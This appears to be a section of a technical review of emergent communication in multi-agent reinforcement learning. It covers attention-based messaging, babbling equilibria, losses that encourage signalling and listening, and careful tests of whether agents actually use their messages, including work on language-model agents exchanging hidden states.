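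An average gives every teammate's message the same weight. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, replaced it with attention. Each sender broadcasts a signature kᵢ with its message vᵢ, and each receiver computes a query qⱼ from its own hidden state. The receiver's input is

cⱼ = Σ αⱼᵢvᵢ, with αⱼᵢ = softmax(qⱼ·kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the signature. The gradient also passes through the weights α, so the reward trains whom to listen to as well as what to send.

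Attention seems most useful when teammates have different goals. In one task, four agents search a 50 × 50 image for coloured shapes. When all four were looking for red, TarMAC and simply averaging the messages both succeeded 89.5% of the time. When the agents had three different target colours between them, the success rate was 85.8% with TarMAC, 82.4% with averaging and 69.1% with no communication. On a hard traffic junction task, a second round of messages before each action raised TarMAC's success rate from 84.6% to 97.1%. Cutting the message to a single number made little difference on the junction task.

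*Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) introduces IC3Net, which combines both kinds of training. Gradients train the content of its continuous messages. REINFORCE trains a binary gate that controls whether an agent sends anything, because that choice is discrete. IC3Net also gives each agent its own reward, because a shared reward doesn't show which agent's message or action helped.

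On a medium-sized traffic junction where cars could not see one another, IC3Net succeeded 89.3% of the time and CommNet 54.3%. Singh and colleagues kept IC3Net's gate open throughout this task because they had found that cooperating agents almost always need to communicate and that a fixed gate speeds up training. The difference is therefore evidence for individual rewards rather than for learning when to communicate.

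### Teams of language models

Language models can use either kind of training. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one model writes a plan and sends the hidden states that produced it to a second model, which acts. The acting model stays frozen while the sender trains. Learning to read hidden states from scratch is unstable, so training begins with mixed messages in which ordinary word embeddings replace some of the hidden states. Training mainly minimizes the error in predicting correct responses rather than maximizing a reward.

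When messages are in words, training a speaker on reward can improve it more than training it on its own successful messages. *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026) trains a speaker to help a listener answer spatial questions. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 6.5 points. Fine-tuning the speaker on messages that had led to correct answers raised it by only 2.2 to 2.3 points, since this method can only reinforce what the speaker already does occasionally. About half of the hardest questions provided no training examples because all four attempts at them had failed.

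### What reward leaves undetermined

Reward depends on what the agents do, not on how they represent one another's goals, so the ReMALIS objective cannot rule out a receiver with its labels reversed. More generally, any reversible relabelling of a receiver's internal codes leaves the reward unchanged if the policy undoes the relabelling. Training therefore does not favour codes that are true probabilities.

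Reward may not even require the receiver to distinguish between beliefs. In the earlier example with noisy messages, the correct belief in A was 0.82 after one message of 0 and 0.93 after two. The receiver goes to B in both cases, so a network that always assigned A a probability of 0.99 would get the same reward. If the receiver could also stay put for a guaranteed reward of 0.85, it should stay put when its belief is 0.82 and go to B when it is 0.93, so it would have to tell the two cases apart. But the network could still represent them with any two different codes.

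The same problem affects gates. *When to Communicate* (2026) calls IC3Net's gate a black box because it learns from reward without any explicit measure of uncertainty or of disagreement between beliefs.

### Adding prediction losses

Designers can add losses that reward accurate predictions directly. In the method of Sun, He and colleagues (2025), in *M2I2*, agents send selected parts of their observations, and each receiver combines them into a summary zₜ. The training loss is

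L = L_RL + β(L_state + L_action)

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss. L_state is the squared error of a decoder that reconstructs the full environment state from zₜ. L_action is the squared error of another network that uses zₜ and zₜ₊₁ to predict the actions all the agents took between those two steps. The true states and actions serve as labels only during training. The combined loss also trains the network that selects what to send, and this network keeps about 60% of the information.

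Sun and colleagues report each method's gain over a team without messages, divided by how much it communicates. This makes M2I2's lead look larger than it is. The table reverses the division to show the gains themselves, in percentage points of games won except for predator-prey, which uses its own score:

| Method | Hallway | Predator-prey | StarCraft | StarCraft, communication maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
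| TarMAC | 49.6 | 32.3 | 19.1 | 17.4 |
| MAIC | 0 | 29.8 | 27.1 | 10.1 |
| MASIA | 98.6 | 32.5 | 46.5 | 28.5 |
| M2I2 | 99.4 | 33.5 | 59.2 | 35.6 |

M2I2 had a clear lead in StarCraft, but in Hallway and predator-prey it performed about as well as MASIA, which also learns by prediction. In Hallway, four agents earn a reward only if they all reach a goal at the same moment.

On three StarCraft maps, a simplified M2I2 did worse without the action loss. This is some evidence that predicting teammates' actions helps, but "intention inference" overstates what the network does. It needs the next summary zₜ₊₁, so it identifies what teammates have just done rather than what they are about to do.

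An extra loss can also help for reasons unrelated to what it predicts. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained language-model agents to predict the results of their actions. The agents scored 69.3% with prediction as a separate loss and 52.6% without any prediction signal. Adding prediction to the reward instead never beat the separate loss. But agents trained on shuffled labels did about as well as those trained on the true ones. A fair test of M2I2's action loss would therefore include a version with shuffled actions.

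### Rewarding an agent for revealing its goal

Training can also favour behaviour that makes the sender's goal easy to infer, even with no receiver present. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice to maximise

J = E[reward] + β I(A; G | S)

Here G is her goal, not the return, and the last term is the mutual information between her action and her goal in a given state. It equals the average of

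KL(π(a | s, g) ‖ π₀(a | s))

where π₀ is her average policy over all goals. A positive β encourages her to reveal her goal, and a negative β encourages her to hide it. Suppose that in one square she steps left with probability 0.9 if her goal is A and 0.1 if it is B, and otherwise steps right. Her average policy is then 0.5 for each, and her step gives 0.53 bits of information about the goal. If she goes up whatever her goal is, she gives none.

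The first test used a 5 × 5 grid with possible goals in the top two corners. With β = 0.025, Alice revealed her goal by moving sideways early, like the sender in the grid example that goes left before going up. With β = −0.025, she hid it by going up as far as she could before turning. A second agent, Bob, then learned to reach the same goal by watching Alice, whose policy was now frozen. He took about 30% longer when she hid the goal than when she revealed it. With β = 0, his results fell in between, closer to those when she revealed it. These figures use the best of ten Bobs for each Alice.

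In that grid, Alice could reveal or hide her goal without taking a longer route. A second game tested whether she would give up reward to do either. Each agent needed a key to open the goal's door, and Alice could hide which door she wanted by taking a longer route to a master key. When trained to hide her goal, she learned to take that route in about half of the training runs. When trained to reveal it, she took the shortest route, just as she did with no information term, so the experiment does not show an agent giving up reward to reveal its goal.

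The same idea works for messages. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) adds a term that favours a speaker whose symbols differ from one episode to the next. The term depends only on the speaker's own probabilities. In the two-target game, it would favour using different symbols for A and B, but it would be equally high whichever symbol stood for A, so it cannot make the receiver adopt the speaker's convention.

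## Why training may never produce a shared convention

The training examples so far began with a receiver that already responded to messages. At the start of real training, the sender picks symbols more or less at random, so the receiver has no reason to respond to them. Each agent can learn to use the channel only if the other already uses it a little, so the team may never start communicating.

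### A flat starting point

In the two-target game with the symbols 0 and 1, one number is enough to describe each agent:

- The sender sends 0 with probability (1 + s)/2 if its goal is A and (1 − s)/2 if its goal is B, so s measures how much the message depends on the goal.
- The receiver goes to B with probability (1 + r)/2 after a 0 and (1 − r)/2 after a 1, so r measures how much its choice depends on the message.

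Both numbers lie between −1 and 1. If the goal is A, the team succeeds when the receiver goes to B, which has probability

½(1 + s) × ½(1 + r) + ½(1 − s) × ½(1 − r) = 0.5 + 0.5sr

The result is the same if the goal is B, so the expected return is J = 0.5 + 0.5sr. Its slopes are

∂J/∂s = 0.5r and ∂J/∂r = 0.5s

If the receiver ignores messages (r = 0), changing the sender doesn't affect the return, and if the messages are random (s = 0), changing the receiver doesn't affect it either. At s = r = 0, the slopes of the return with respect to s and r are therefore both zero, and the team earns 0.5, the same as it would without messages.

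The game has two best solutions, which *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes as its two signalling systems. The symbol 0 stands for A at s = r = 1 and for B at s = r = −1. Each system earns 1, but a sender from one and a receiver from the other earn 0. This matters when agents from separate training runs have to work together.

A tiny departure from zero is enough to start learning. If training adjusts s and r directly with a step size of 0.1, each exact update multiplies s + r by 1.05 and s − r by 0.95. Agents therefore end at the first convention if s + r starts positive and at the second if it starts negative. Reaching 0.5 takes about 80 updates from s = r = 0.01 and about 175 from s = r = 0.0001.

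The noise in single-episode updates is much larger than the average update. At s = r = 0.01, each REINFORCE gradient for the sender is close to +0.5 or −0.5, but the average is only 0.005. The sender would have to average about 10,000 episodes for the signal to be as large as the noise.

### Babbling

Game theorists know this problem from signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. In a *babbling equilibrium*, the sender's signals carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the situation at s = r = 0.

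Simple learners escape from babbling in the smallest game, which has two states, two signals and two acts. This is the two-target game with the acts relabelled. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) cites a 2009 proof that players eventually reach one of the two signalling systems if they choose each option with a probability proportional to the reward it has earned so far.

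Hu and colleagues prove that in larger games, the same learners can settle permanently on a flawed code. With three goals and three symbols, for example, a sender might use one symbol for both A and B and the other two symbols for C. The receiver then guesses the goal correctly two times out of three on average, and neither agent can do better by changing alone.

Even with two goals, agents can get stuck in babbling if one goal is more common. Suppose the goal is A 70% of the time. A receiver that ignores messages and always goes to A earns an average return of 0.7, while perfect messages would raise this to 1. If the sender names its goal correctly with probability p, the receiver should go to B after the message "B" only if 0.3p > 0.7(1 − p), which means p > 0.7. Until the sender is right more than 70% of the time, the receiver does best to ignore it, and a sender that is ignored has no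 reason to improve.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that if the task has a single best policy without messages, the receiver should ignore any sender whose messages are close enough to random. Many training algorithms make the problem worse by giving agents a bonus for varied choices, which pushes the sender back towards random symbols. Eccles and colleagues call this a *joint exploration* problem because both agents have to try out the channel at the same time and in compatible ways.

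### One learned bit against a plan

In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, agents did far worse with learned messages than with messages built from a plan. Two agents start on random squares of a grid and must occupy two goals. The team earns 1 when they stand on different goals, loses 0.1 when they stand on the same one, and loses 0.01 per step, for up to 200 steps. In the main tests, each agent sees only what is within two squares of it.

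The first type of agent sends one bit, which its policy network chooses along with its action. The second type sends a compressed forecast of its next three steps, much as in Intention Sharing. The success rates were:

| Grid | No messages | One learned bit | Plan message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The paper doesn't report the number of training runs or any measure of variation. Its comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a message's content from that of its capacity. The plan message has eight symbols with eight possible values each, so it can carry up to 24 bits, while the learned message can carry only one.

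Limited capacity probably doesn't fully explain the failure, because the researchers also tried larger learned messages and they did no better. Of the 17 settings listed, only two achieved a success rate above 1%, and both used a single symbol with two or three possible values. The largest setting, four symbols with 100 values each, could carry about 26.6 bits, more than the plan message. The researchers suggest that a larger message space adds noise and makes it harder to learn which message led to a reward.

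But the plan agents also had to learn from reward what their symbols meant, and the paper doesn't establish why they learned this with 24 bits when the others failed. A one-bit plan message would have been a useful comparison.

The one-bit channel contributed little even where the team did well. On a 6 × 6 grid where both agents could see everything, replacing every message with 0 lowered success only from 89.4% to 88.6%. When they could see only three squares away, success fell from 31.89% to 30.26%. In the fully visible grid, one agent moved up 13.5% of the time after a 0 and 4.5% after a 1, but the message may not have caused this large difference. Both agents saw the same situation, which could have influenced both the message and the action.

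Another test comes closest to the problem of private goals. Each agent saw only its teammate's goal, so the agents had to exchange information to succeed. The one-bit agents failed to learn this task too.

### Two senders with the same number of bits

In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) object that the grid results might only show that one bit is too few. They therefore gave a scripted sender and a learned sender the same four symbols, or 2 bits per decision. The scripted sender signals which of four places contains the target, so only the receiver has to learn, while the learned sender has to develop its own code.

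They used three simulated robot tasks. In the first, a drone sees the goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there. In the second, two arms carry a bar to a target that only one of them can see, and the other arm cannot sense the bar's position either. In the third, two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles. Average success over 25 training runs was:

| Task | Silence | Learned code | Scripted code |
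|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and vehicle | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Two arms | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 |
| Two humanoids | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The humanoids don't need messages because each can feel through the handles where the other is going. The arms do need them, and the scripted code shows that 2 bits are enough. Yet the arms' improvement with the learned code over sending no messages is well within the variation between runs, and too little capacity cannot explain that result.

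The zero in the first row is misleading because the silent vehicle learned to stand still, whereas a scripted vehicle that drove to one of the four places succeeded 24.2% of the time. The silent agents' 0.0% in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* may have a similar cause. Two hundred steps should be enough for each agent to search a 10 × 10 grid and stop at the first goal it finds, which would leave them on different goals about half the time.

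To find out what the learned sender lacked, Chauhan and Bera had it begin training with a receiver that had already trained on the scripted code. Success in the two-arm task rose from 0.562 to 0.857. The learned channel can therefore carry a good code, and the code persists through further training. They conclude that the hard part is discovering the code. The trained receiver accounts for only part of the increase, because these agents also inherited movement skills and had twice as many training steps. A control group that inherited movement skills from a silent team would separate these effects.

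Other ways of training the channel did not close the gap. RIAL, which learns messages from reward alone, reached 0.691, and a centralised critic reached 0.531. All these agents trained for 15 million steps with variants of one algorithm, PPO, so a different algorithm or longer training might still succeed. Stopping early can be misleading. The learned channel used only one of its symbols for roughly the first 2 million steps, and a channel that looked like a failure at 0.38 reached 0.98 by 13 million steps.

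### Exploration and shared policies

Agents have to explore to find a convention, but exploration makes each agent a less reliable partner. In the game where the goal is A 70% of the time, suppose the sender has learned to be right 80% of the time. If it sends a random symbol in 40% of episodes, it is right only 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68% of the time. The receiver should then ignore the messages and always guess A, which is right 70% of the time, even though the sender's code would be worth following if the sender stopped exploring.

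In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) found a related collapse in a much larger system. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents shared one network, which estimated the values of cooperating and defecting. The more the agents explored during training, the less they cooperated in later tests. Learning had stopped and exploration was fixed at a low level in these tests, so the low cooperation came from what the network had learned.

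The estimated values stayed stable, but the gap between the two actions' values shrank almost to zero. Giving the network two more inputs, the current amount of exploration and the stage of training, kept cooperation roughly steady as exploration increased. Either input alone was less reliable. This suggests that the original network could not distinguish neighbours that defected by policy from those that defected by chance.

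Splitting the agents among ten networks also made the results less sensitive to high exploration, which Weng and Lee take as evidence against sharing one network. But those agents cooperated so much less overall that the researchers had to set their threshold for collapse at 15% cooperation instead of 55%. Sharing weights isn't always harmful, since it helped DIAL's agents learn to communicate.

The experiment is only an analogy for a message channel, because the agents sent no messages. Each agent also earned its own payoff, which gave it a reason to defect that agents with a shared reward don't have.

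### Rewarding signalling and listening

One remedy is to give each agent a reason to use the channel before the other does. Eccles and colleagues add a loss for the sender that encourages *positive signalling*, where messages are statistically related to what the sender observes or does, and a loss for the receiver that encourages *positive listening*, where a received message changes what the receiver does.

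For a message m and the sender's history x, the signalling loss is

L_signal = −λH(m) + E[(H(m | x) − H_target)²]

H(m) is the entropy of messages across all situations, so the first term favours using every symbol equally often. The second term favours a fairly predictable message in each situation. Its target entropy is usually half the maximum, because aiming for fully predictable messages led to poor solutions. In the original two-target game, this loss is lowest at s = 0.78 or s = −0.78.

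The listening loss is

L_listen = −Σₐ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|

Here x is the receiver's history, x′ is the same history without messages, and π̄ is a learned estimate of what the receiver would do without them. In the two-target game the loss equals −|r|, so minimizing it pushes r away from zero in whichever direction r has started to move, which gives the sender a gradient to learn from.

Neither loss favours one convention over the other, so the reward still has to bring the two agents into agreement. Losses weighted too heavily could hold the agents at s = 0.78 and r = −1, where the team succeeds only 11% of the time.

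Eccles and colleagues tested the losses on two tasks, with 50 training runs per setting. In the first, a speaker and a listener each see a handwritten digit, and the listener has to give the sum. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent can easily find the treasure but not reach it, while the other can reach it but would have to search several tunnels. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agents clearly did better than a team without messages:

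| Added losses | Sum of digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening only | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling only | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The order of learning in the digit task supports the explanation. With the listening loss, the speaker's possible gain from the channel increased first and the listener's followed. With the signalling loss, the order reversed. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener did not help, because a speaker can have influence without making its message depend on what it sees. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* reports similar trouble with a reward for influential messages. A large reward disrupted the main task, and a small one had no effect.

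The losses get agents to start communicating but do not guarantee a good code. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, the first agent reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel, leaving its teammate to search the others.

### Choosing the message that is easiest to interpret

Bhatt and Buro (2021), in *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, change how the sender picks a message. They noticed a vicious cycle in a three-state game. In one state, a safe action earns nearly as much reward as the best action, and it also suits another state, so the receiver learns to use it in both. The sender then gains little by sending different messages for the two states, and the receiver never gets the information it would need to stop using the safe action.

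In their method, the sender works out which message would make its true state most probable to a receiver that applies Bayes' rule. This means choosing the message with the highest value of

p(m | state) / p(m)

Suppose a sender in the two-target game has learned to assign symbol 0 a probability of 0.60 for goal A and 0.55 for goal B. If it always sent the more probable symbol, it would send 0 for both goals. Suppose it instead divides each symbol's probability for the current goal by that symbol's average probability across both goals, and sends the symbol with the higher ratio. The averages are 0.575 for 0 and 0.425 for 1. For A, the ratios are 0.60/0.575 = 1.04 for 0 and 0.40/0.425 = 0.94 for 1, so it sends 0. For B, they are 0.96 and 1.06, so it sends 1. The sender now always uses a different symbol for each goal, even though the probabilities it learned differ by only five percentage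 points, so the receiver can learn what each symbol means.

Across 1,000 random games with three states and another 1,000 with 32, agents using this method reached the best solution in nearly every run. In Treasure Hunt, where the sender can only approximate the calculation, agents communicated usefully in 11 of 12 runs with the method and 5 of 12 without it. The signalling loss did better when Bhatt and Buro tested it themselves, succeeding in all 12 runs and earning a higher average reward.

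### Finding the channel before using it

Some agents also have to learn where communication is possible. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) studies a maze in which a receiver must choose between two exits and only the sender knows the correct one. Messages get through only when both agents are in working phone booths. The team earns 1 for the correct exit and loses 0.5 for the wrong one, so guessing earns 0.25 on average.

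Their method has two stages. First, the agents earn an extra reward for being where the sender's actions can affect what the receiver observes:

R′ = R + βI(A₁; O₂)

The last term is the mutual information between the sender's action and the receiver's observation. An added loss encourages the sender to use its message actions once it is there. During this stage, each agent treats its teammate's past actions as if they had been random, which keeps the pair from forming a convention too early. In the second stage, the agents use DIAL to learn what the messages mean.

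Every comparison method ended with a reward of 0.25, the same as guessing, because the senders never found the booth. The two-stage method did much better, but it fell back to guessing without either the information reward or DIAL. It also did worse when the researchers allowed conventions to form during the first stage. These results come from four training runs per method. The two-stage method also needs a simulator to calculate the mutual information, and a designer has to choose when to switch stages.

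### Messages that describe the observation

Another way to avoid joint exploration is to stop training the sender on reward. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021), each agent compresses its own observation into a few discrete symbols and learns to reconstruct the observation from them. It broadcasts these symbols, and only the receiver's use of them is trained on reward. The messages therefore carry information even before the receiver has learned to use them.

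They compared this with other methods on three tasks. In the first, two agents each see a picture and must identify the other agent's picture. In the second, two agents must open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents search for a goal in as few steps as possible.

| Training of messages | Pictures: reward | Doors: reward | Search: steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
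| Reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Reward, with signalling and listening losses | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Reconstruction | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

Training the sender on reward as well made the results worse in the first two tasks and no better in the third. This fits the idea that the difficulty comes from both sides searching for a code at once.

The weakness of reconstruction for intention sharing is that it rewards the sender for encoding every detail of an observation. A private goal may be a tiny part of what an agent observes, so a sender with a narrow channel could use all its symbols on details unrelated to the goal. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when agents have to be selective. A designer could reduce the problem by having the sender reconstruct only its intention record.

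It is also unclear how well these remedies work on tasks where ordinary training fails. Chauhan and Bera tried reconstruction and the losses of Eccles and colleagues with 2-bit messages, but only in the drone task, where each scored 0.931 and ordinary training scored 0.983. They did not try either in the two-arm task, where ordinary training failed. If a designer can list the possible goals in advance, a scripted code is the safer choice. The receiver can learn that code first, so that it already responds to messages when the sender starts learning.

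## Testing whether the messages are understood and used

A team can have a channel and earn a high reward without communicating. The messages may carry no information, the receivers may ignore them, or the receivers may already know what they contain. Four tests, run in this order, can tell these cases apart:

| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train a second team without a working channel and compare returns | The channel raised the return | Which information helped |
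| 2. Measure how closely messages match the sender's intention | The messages contain information about the intention | Whether any receiver uses it |
| 3. Change the messages that a trained team receives | Receivers respond to the messages | Whether a team trained without them would do worse |
| 4. Compare the receiver's belief with the sender's true intention | The receiver has accurate information about the intention | Whether its policy uses that information |

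For the first test, *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) recommends training the second team from scratch rather than switching off the messages of a team that learned with them. *RAVEN* (2026) reports both comparisons. The second team's networks should also be the same size as the first team's because, as Lazaridou and Baroni point out, the extra capacity that comes with a channel can help agents learn even if they never communicate through it. One way to match the size is to keep the second team's message networks but replace every message with a random symbol throughout training.

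Equal returns do not prove that the first team ignores its messages. The second team may have found another way to coordinate, such as a fixed rule about who goes left.

### Signalling without listening

A common measure for the second test is *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Here p(a, m) is the fraction of episodes in which the agent sends m and then does a. In the two-target game, a sender whose message is right 90% of the time has

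SC = 0.9 × log(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log(0.05/0.25) = 0.368

with natural logarithms. A perfect sender has log 2 = 0.693, and a random one has 0.

Lowe and colleagues showed that this measure can be high when the messages have no use. They trained two agents with REINFORCE on games with two, four or eight actions per agent and 4, 6 or 10 symbols. In each round, both agents saw both agents' new, randomly drawn payoff tables, exchanged one symbol each, and then acted at the same time. Each agent had its own reward, which depended on both agents' actions. Their interests partly overlapped, but they were not a pure team.

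After training, the agents' messages gave information about their next actions. The researchers then repeated the training under three other conditions:

| Training condition | SC, 2 actions | SC, 4 actions | SC, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receivers see random symbols instead of the messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| The message layer keeps its random starting weights | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
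| Actions and messages come from separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the second row, the messages could not affect anyone, yet speaker consistency was about the same as in normal training. Average rewards were also nearly the same, at 1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with random symbols in the smallest games, so the channel added nothing.

The messages varied with the actions because of the network's design. Each agent had two shared layers, followed by one output layer for actions and another for messages. To choose actions well, the shared layers must learn features that distinguish situations requiring different actions. The message layer uses the same features, so its output tends to vary with the action even if its weights are random.

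Suppose one shared feature is +1 when the agent is about to go left and −1 when it is about to go right. If the message layer happens to start with a weight of 1.4 on this feature, the agent sends symbol 0 with probability sigmoid(1.4) = 0.80 before going left and 0.20 before going right. Its speaker consistency is then 0.19, even though it hasn't learned to communicate. With separate networks, nothing in training would push the message network to learn this feature.

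The receivers had little use for the messages because they could see both payoff tables. When Lowe and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the other agent's action, leaving out that agent's message barely reduced accuracy. Messages would be less redundant if the sender had a private goal, but an accidental correlation between messages and actions could still arise in any agent that uses shared layers for both. A designer can check for this correlation by measuring signalling with an untrained message layer, as in the third row.

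Tests of intention sharing should compare the message with the part of the intention it is supposed to convey, which is often not the next action. In the grid example, the sender's first three moves are "up" for both goals, so a message that perfectly identifies the goal has a speaker consistency of 0 during those moves, even though its mutual information with the goal is 0.693. The meaning of "speaker consistency" also varies between papers. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for how similar an agent's messages are when they follow the same type of event.

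### Measuring causal influence

*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by training a classifier to predict a receiver's action from the messages it gets. But a correlation between messages and actions is not enough to show listening, because the sender and receiver may both be reacting to the same scene. This could explain why, in the grid task, one agent moved up three times as often after a 0 as after a 1.

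Such a measure can also miss a receiver that uses the messages. Suppose the team must split up in half of the episodes and meet in the other half, and the receiver knows which is required. It goes to the target named in the message when the team must meet, and to the other target when the team must split up. Its action depends on the message in every episode, but over all episodes its action has no correlation with the symbol.

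*Causal influence of communication*, or CIC, avoids both problems. The experimenter holds the receiver's observation o fixed, feeds in each possible message in turn, and records the receiver's action probabilities π(a | o, m). The formula is the one for speaker consistency, but a is now the receiver's action and

p(a, m) = π(a | o, m) p(m)

The result is averaged over many situations. If the message has no effect, p(a, m) = p(a) p(m), so the logarithm and the influence are both zero.

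The choice of p(m) matters. Lowe and colleagues' printed algorithm weights each message by the probability that the sender would choose it in that situation. The table compares this with giving every message the same weight in the two-target game:

| Sender | Receiver | SC | CIC, equal weights | CIC, sender's weights | Team's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | Ignores messages | 0.368 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
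| Right 90% of the time | Goes to the unnamed target | 0.368 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.9 |
| Always right | Goes to the unnamed target | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 1 |
| Random | Goes to the unnamed target | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 |

With the sender's weights, the best team scores 0, because a sender that always names its goal never sends the other symbol in that situation and the formula has no variation to measure. Equal weights are therefore better for a team whose sender always uses the same symbol for each goal. In the last row, the receiver responds to messages that carry no information, which is the opposite of the failure in Lowe and colleagues' agents.

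Lowe and colleagues also report a minimum CIC of 1.386 for the smallest games and describe it as the value when messages have no effect, but their formula gives zero in that case. The reported minimum equals ln 4, and the minima for the larger games, 1.792 and 2.303, equal ln 6 and ln 10, which are the logarithms of the numbers of symbols. A calculation with equal weights that used p(a | m) in the numerator instead of p(a, m) would add exactly these amounts.

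If that is what happened, the true averages are about 0.022, 0.005 and less than 0.001, so the agents still listened very little. However, the paper treats a game as showing almost no effect if its value is within 2% of the minimum, as 89.3% of the smallest games were. This cut-off is looser than it looks, because 2% of 1.386 is 0.028, and a message that changes the probability of an action from 38% to 62% can have an influence of that size. The equal rewards with real and random messages are stronger evidence that the channel was useless.

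### Replacing messages in a trained team

CIC measures changes in the receiver's next action. To see how much the team depends on communication over a whole task, an experimenter can replace the messages and measure the return. The simplest replacement is a list of zeros, but this test can mislead because the receiver may never have received such an input in training.

For example, let symbol 0 enter the receiver's network as (m₀, m₁) = (1, 0) and symbol 1 as (0, 1), and let the receiver go to B with probability sigmoid(2m₀ + 2m₁ − 1). Both symbols give sigmoid(1) = 73%, so the receiver acts the same way whichever one it gets. Replacing the message with zeros gives sigmoid(−1) = 27%, a large change that comes only from the unfamiliar input. Lowe and colleagues warn about this problem, but their formal definition of positive listening compares a message with a vector of zeros, so this receiver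 would count as listening.

Replacing a message with another real message avoids the problem, although the result depends on which message the experimenter chooses. Suppose the goal in the two-target game is A 70% of the time, the message is right 90% of the time, and the receiver goes to the unnamed target:

| What the receiver gets | Success |
|---|---|
| The sender's real message | 0.90 |
| "A" every time | 0.70 |
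| "B" every time | 0.30 |
| Either symbol with equal probability | 0.50 |
| The message from a different, randomly chosen episode | 0.56 |
| Nothing, after training without messages | 0.70 |

Using messages from other episodes is usually the fairest of these replacements, because it preserves each symbol's frequency and breaks only its connection with the present goal. Here this replacement causes a loss of 0.34, but the channel adds only 0.20 over a team that learned without one. Replacement measures how much a trained team relies on its messages, which may be more than the team gains from having the channel. The choice of a constant can also hide or exaggerate this reliance, so the small loss in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* when every bit was set to 0 would be more informative alongside the result when every bit is set to 1.

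### Tests on intention messages

Vyaltsev and colleagues tried several replacements on DMM, their path-finding method in which agents exchange and revise scores for their next actions. A normal DMM message combines these scores with features that the network has learned to send. The researchers changed what neighbours received but left each agent's own scores and final choice rule alone. They used 128 mazes for each team size, four rounds of messages and no retraining. They plot the success rates but don't print the values, so the table gives only the pattern:

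| What neighbours received | Success in large teams |
|---|---|
| Current scores and learned features | Highest |
| Current scores only | Slightly lower |
| Learned features only | Much lower |
| Learned features and each agent's initial scores, repeated every round | Much lower |
| Complete messages, shuffled among the agents | Much lower |

Removing the scores gives agents an unfamiliar input, which could itself explain the drop in performance. Freezing the scores at their first-round values is a better test because neighbours still receive scores of the usual kind, although undecided scores would be unusual in the last round. The similar drop suggests that agents need to know how their neighbours' choices are changing. Shuffling keeps all the message values but gives them to the wrong agents, and the drop in that test shows that familiar values are not enough without the right context.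 The pattern was the same before and after the researchers fine-tuned the agents by reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning made them more robust to every change.

The researchers also varied the number of rounds without retraining. In the corridor task, cutting the exchange from four rounds to two lowered the rate of compatible choices from 94.8% to 83.7%.

Vyaltsev and colleagues note that the message tests measure what their trained agents rely on, not how well agents would do if trained without the scores. The nearest comparison is with LC-MAPF, an earlier method that exchanges learned features but no scores. The fine-tuned DMM agents solved all the warehouse tasks with 192 agents, compared with 93.8% for LC-MAPF, and 92.2% of the city-map tasks with 256 agents, compared with 80.5%. The two methods use the same type of network and training data, but LC-MAPF was not fine-tuned in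 this way, so the scores may not account for the whole difference.

### Tests on language models

Messages between language models can be hard to inspect, especially if the models send internal vectors instead of words. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) tested a channel of this kind on three tasks. In the first, two agents each have one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. In the second, the agents have to combine a chain of made-up facts. In the third, one agent knows which of ten codes the team needs and the other has the list of codes, so they have to exchange a request and a reply. The researchers trained the channels on correct answers, not on a team reward.

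| Message to the receiver | Science questions | Made-up facts | Code lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% correct | 8.6% | 9.8% |
| From the present example | 80.8% | 72.9% | 100.0% |
| From another example | 46.8% | 9.3% | 0.0% |

On the science questions and the code lookup, the receiver did worse with the wrong message than with no message, so it was clearly using the content. The size of the drop depends partly on the design, because the replacement message came from an example with a different answer, which is closer to sending "B" when the goal is A than to sending a random symbol.

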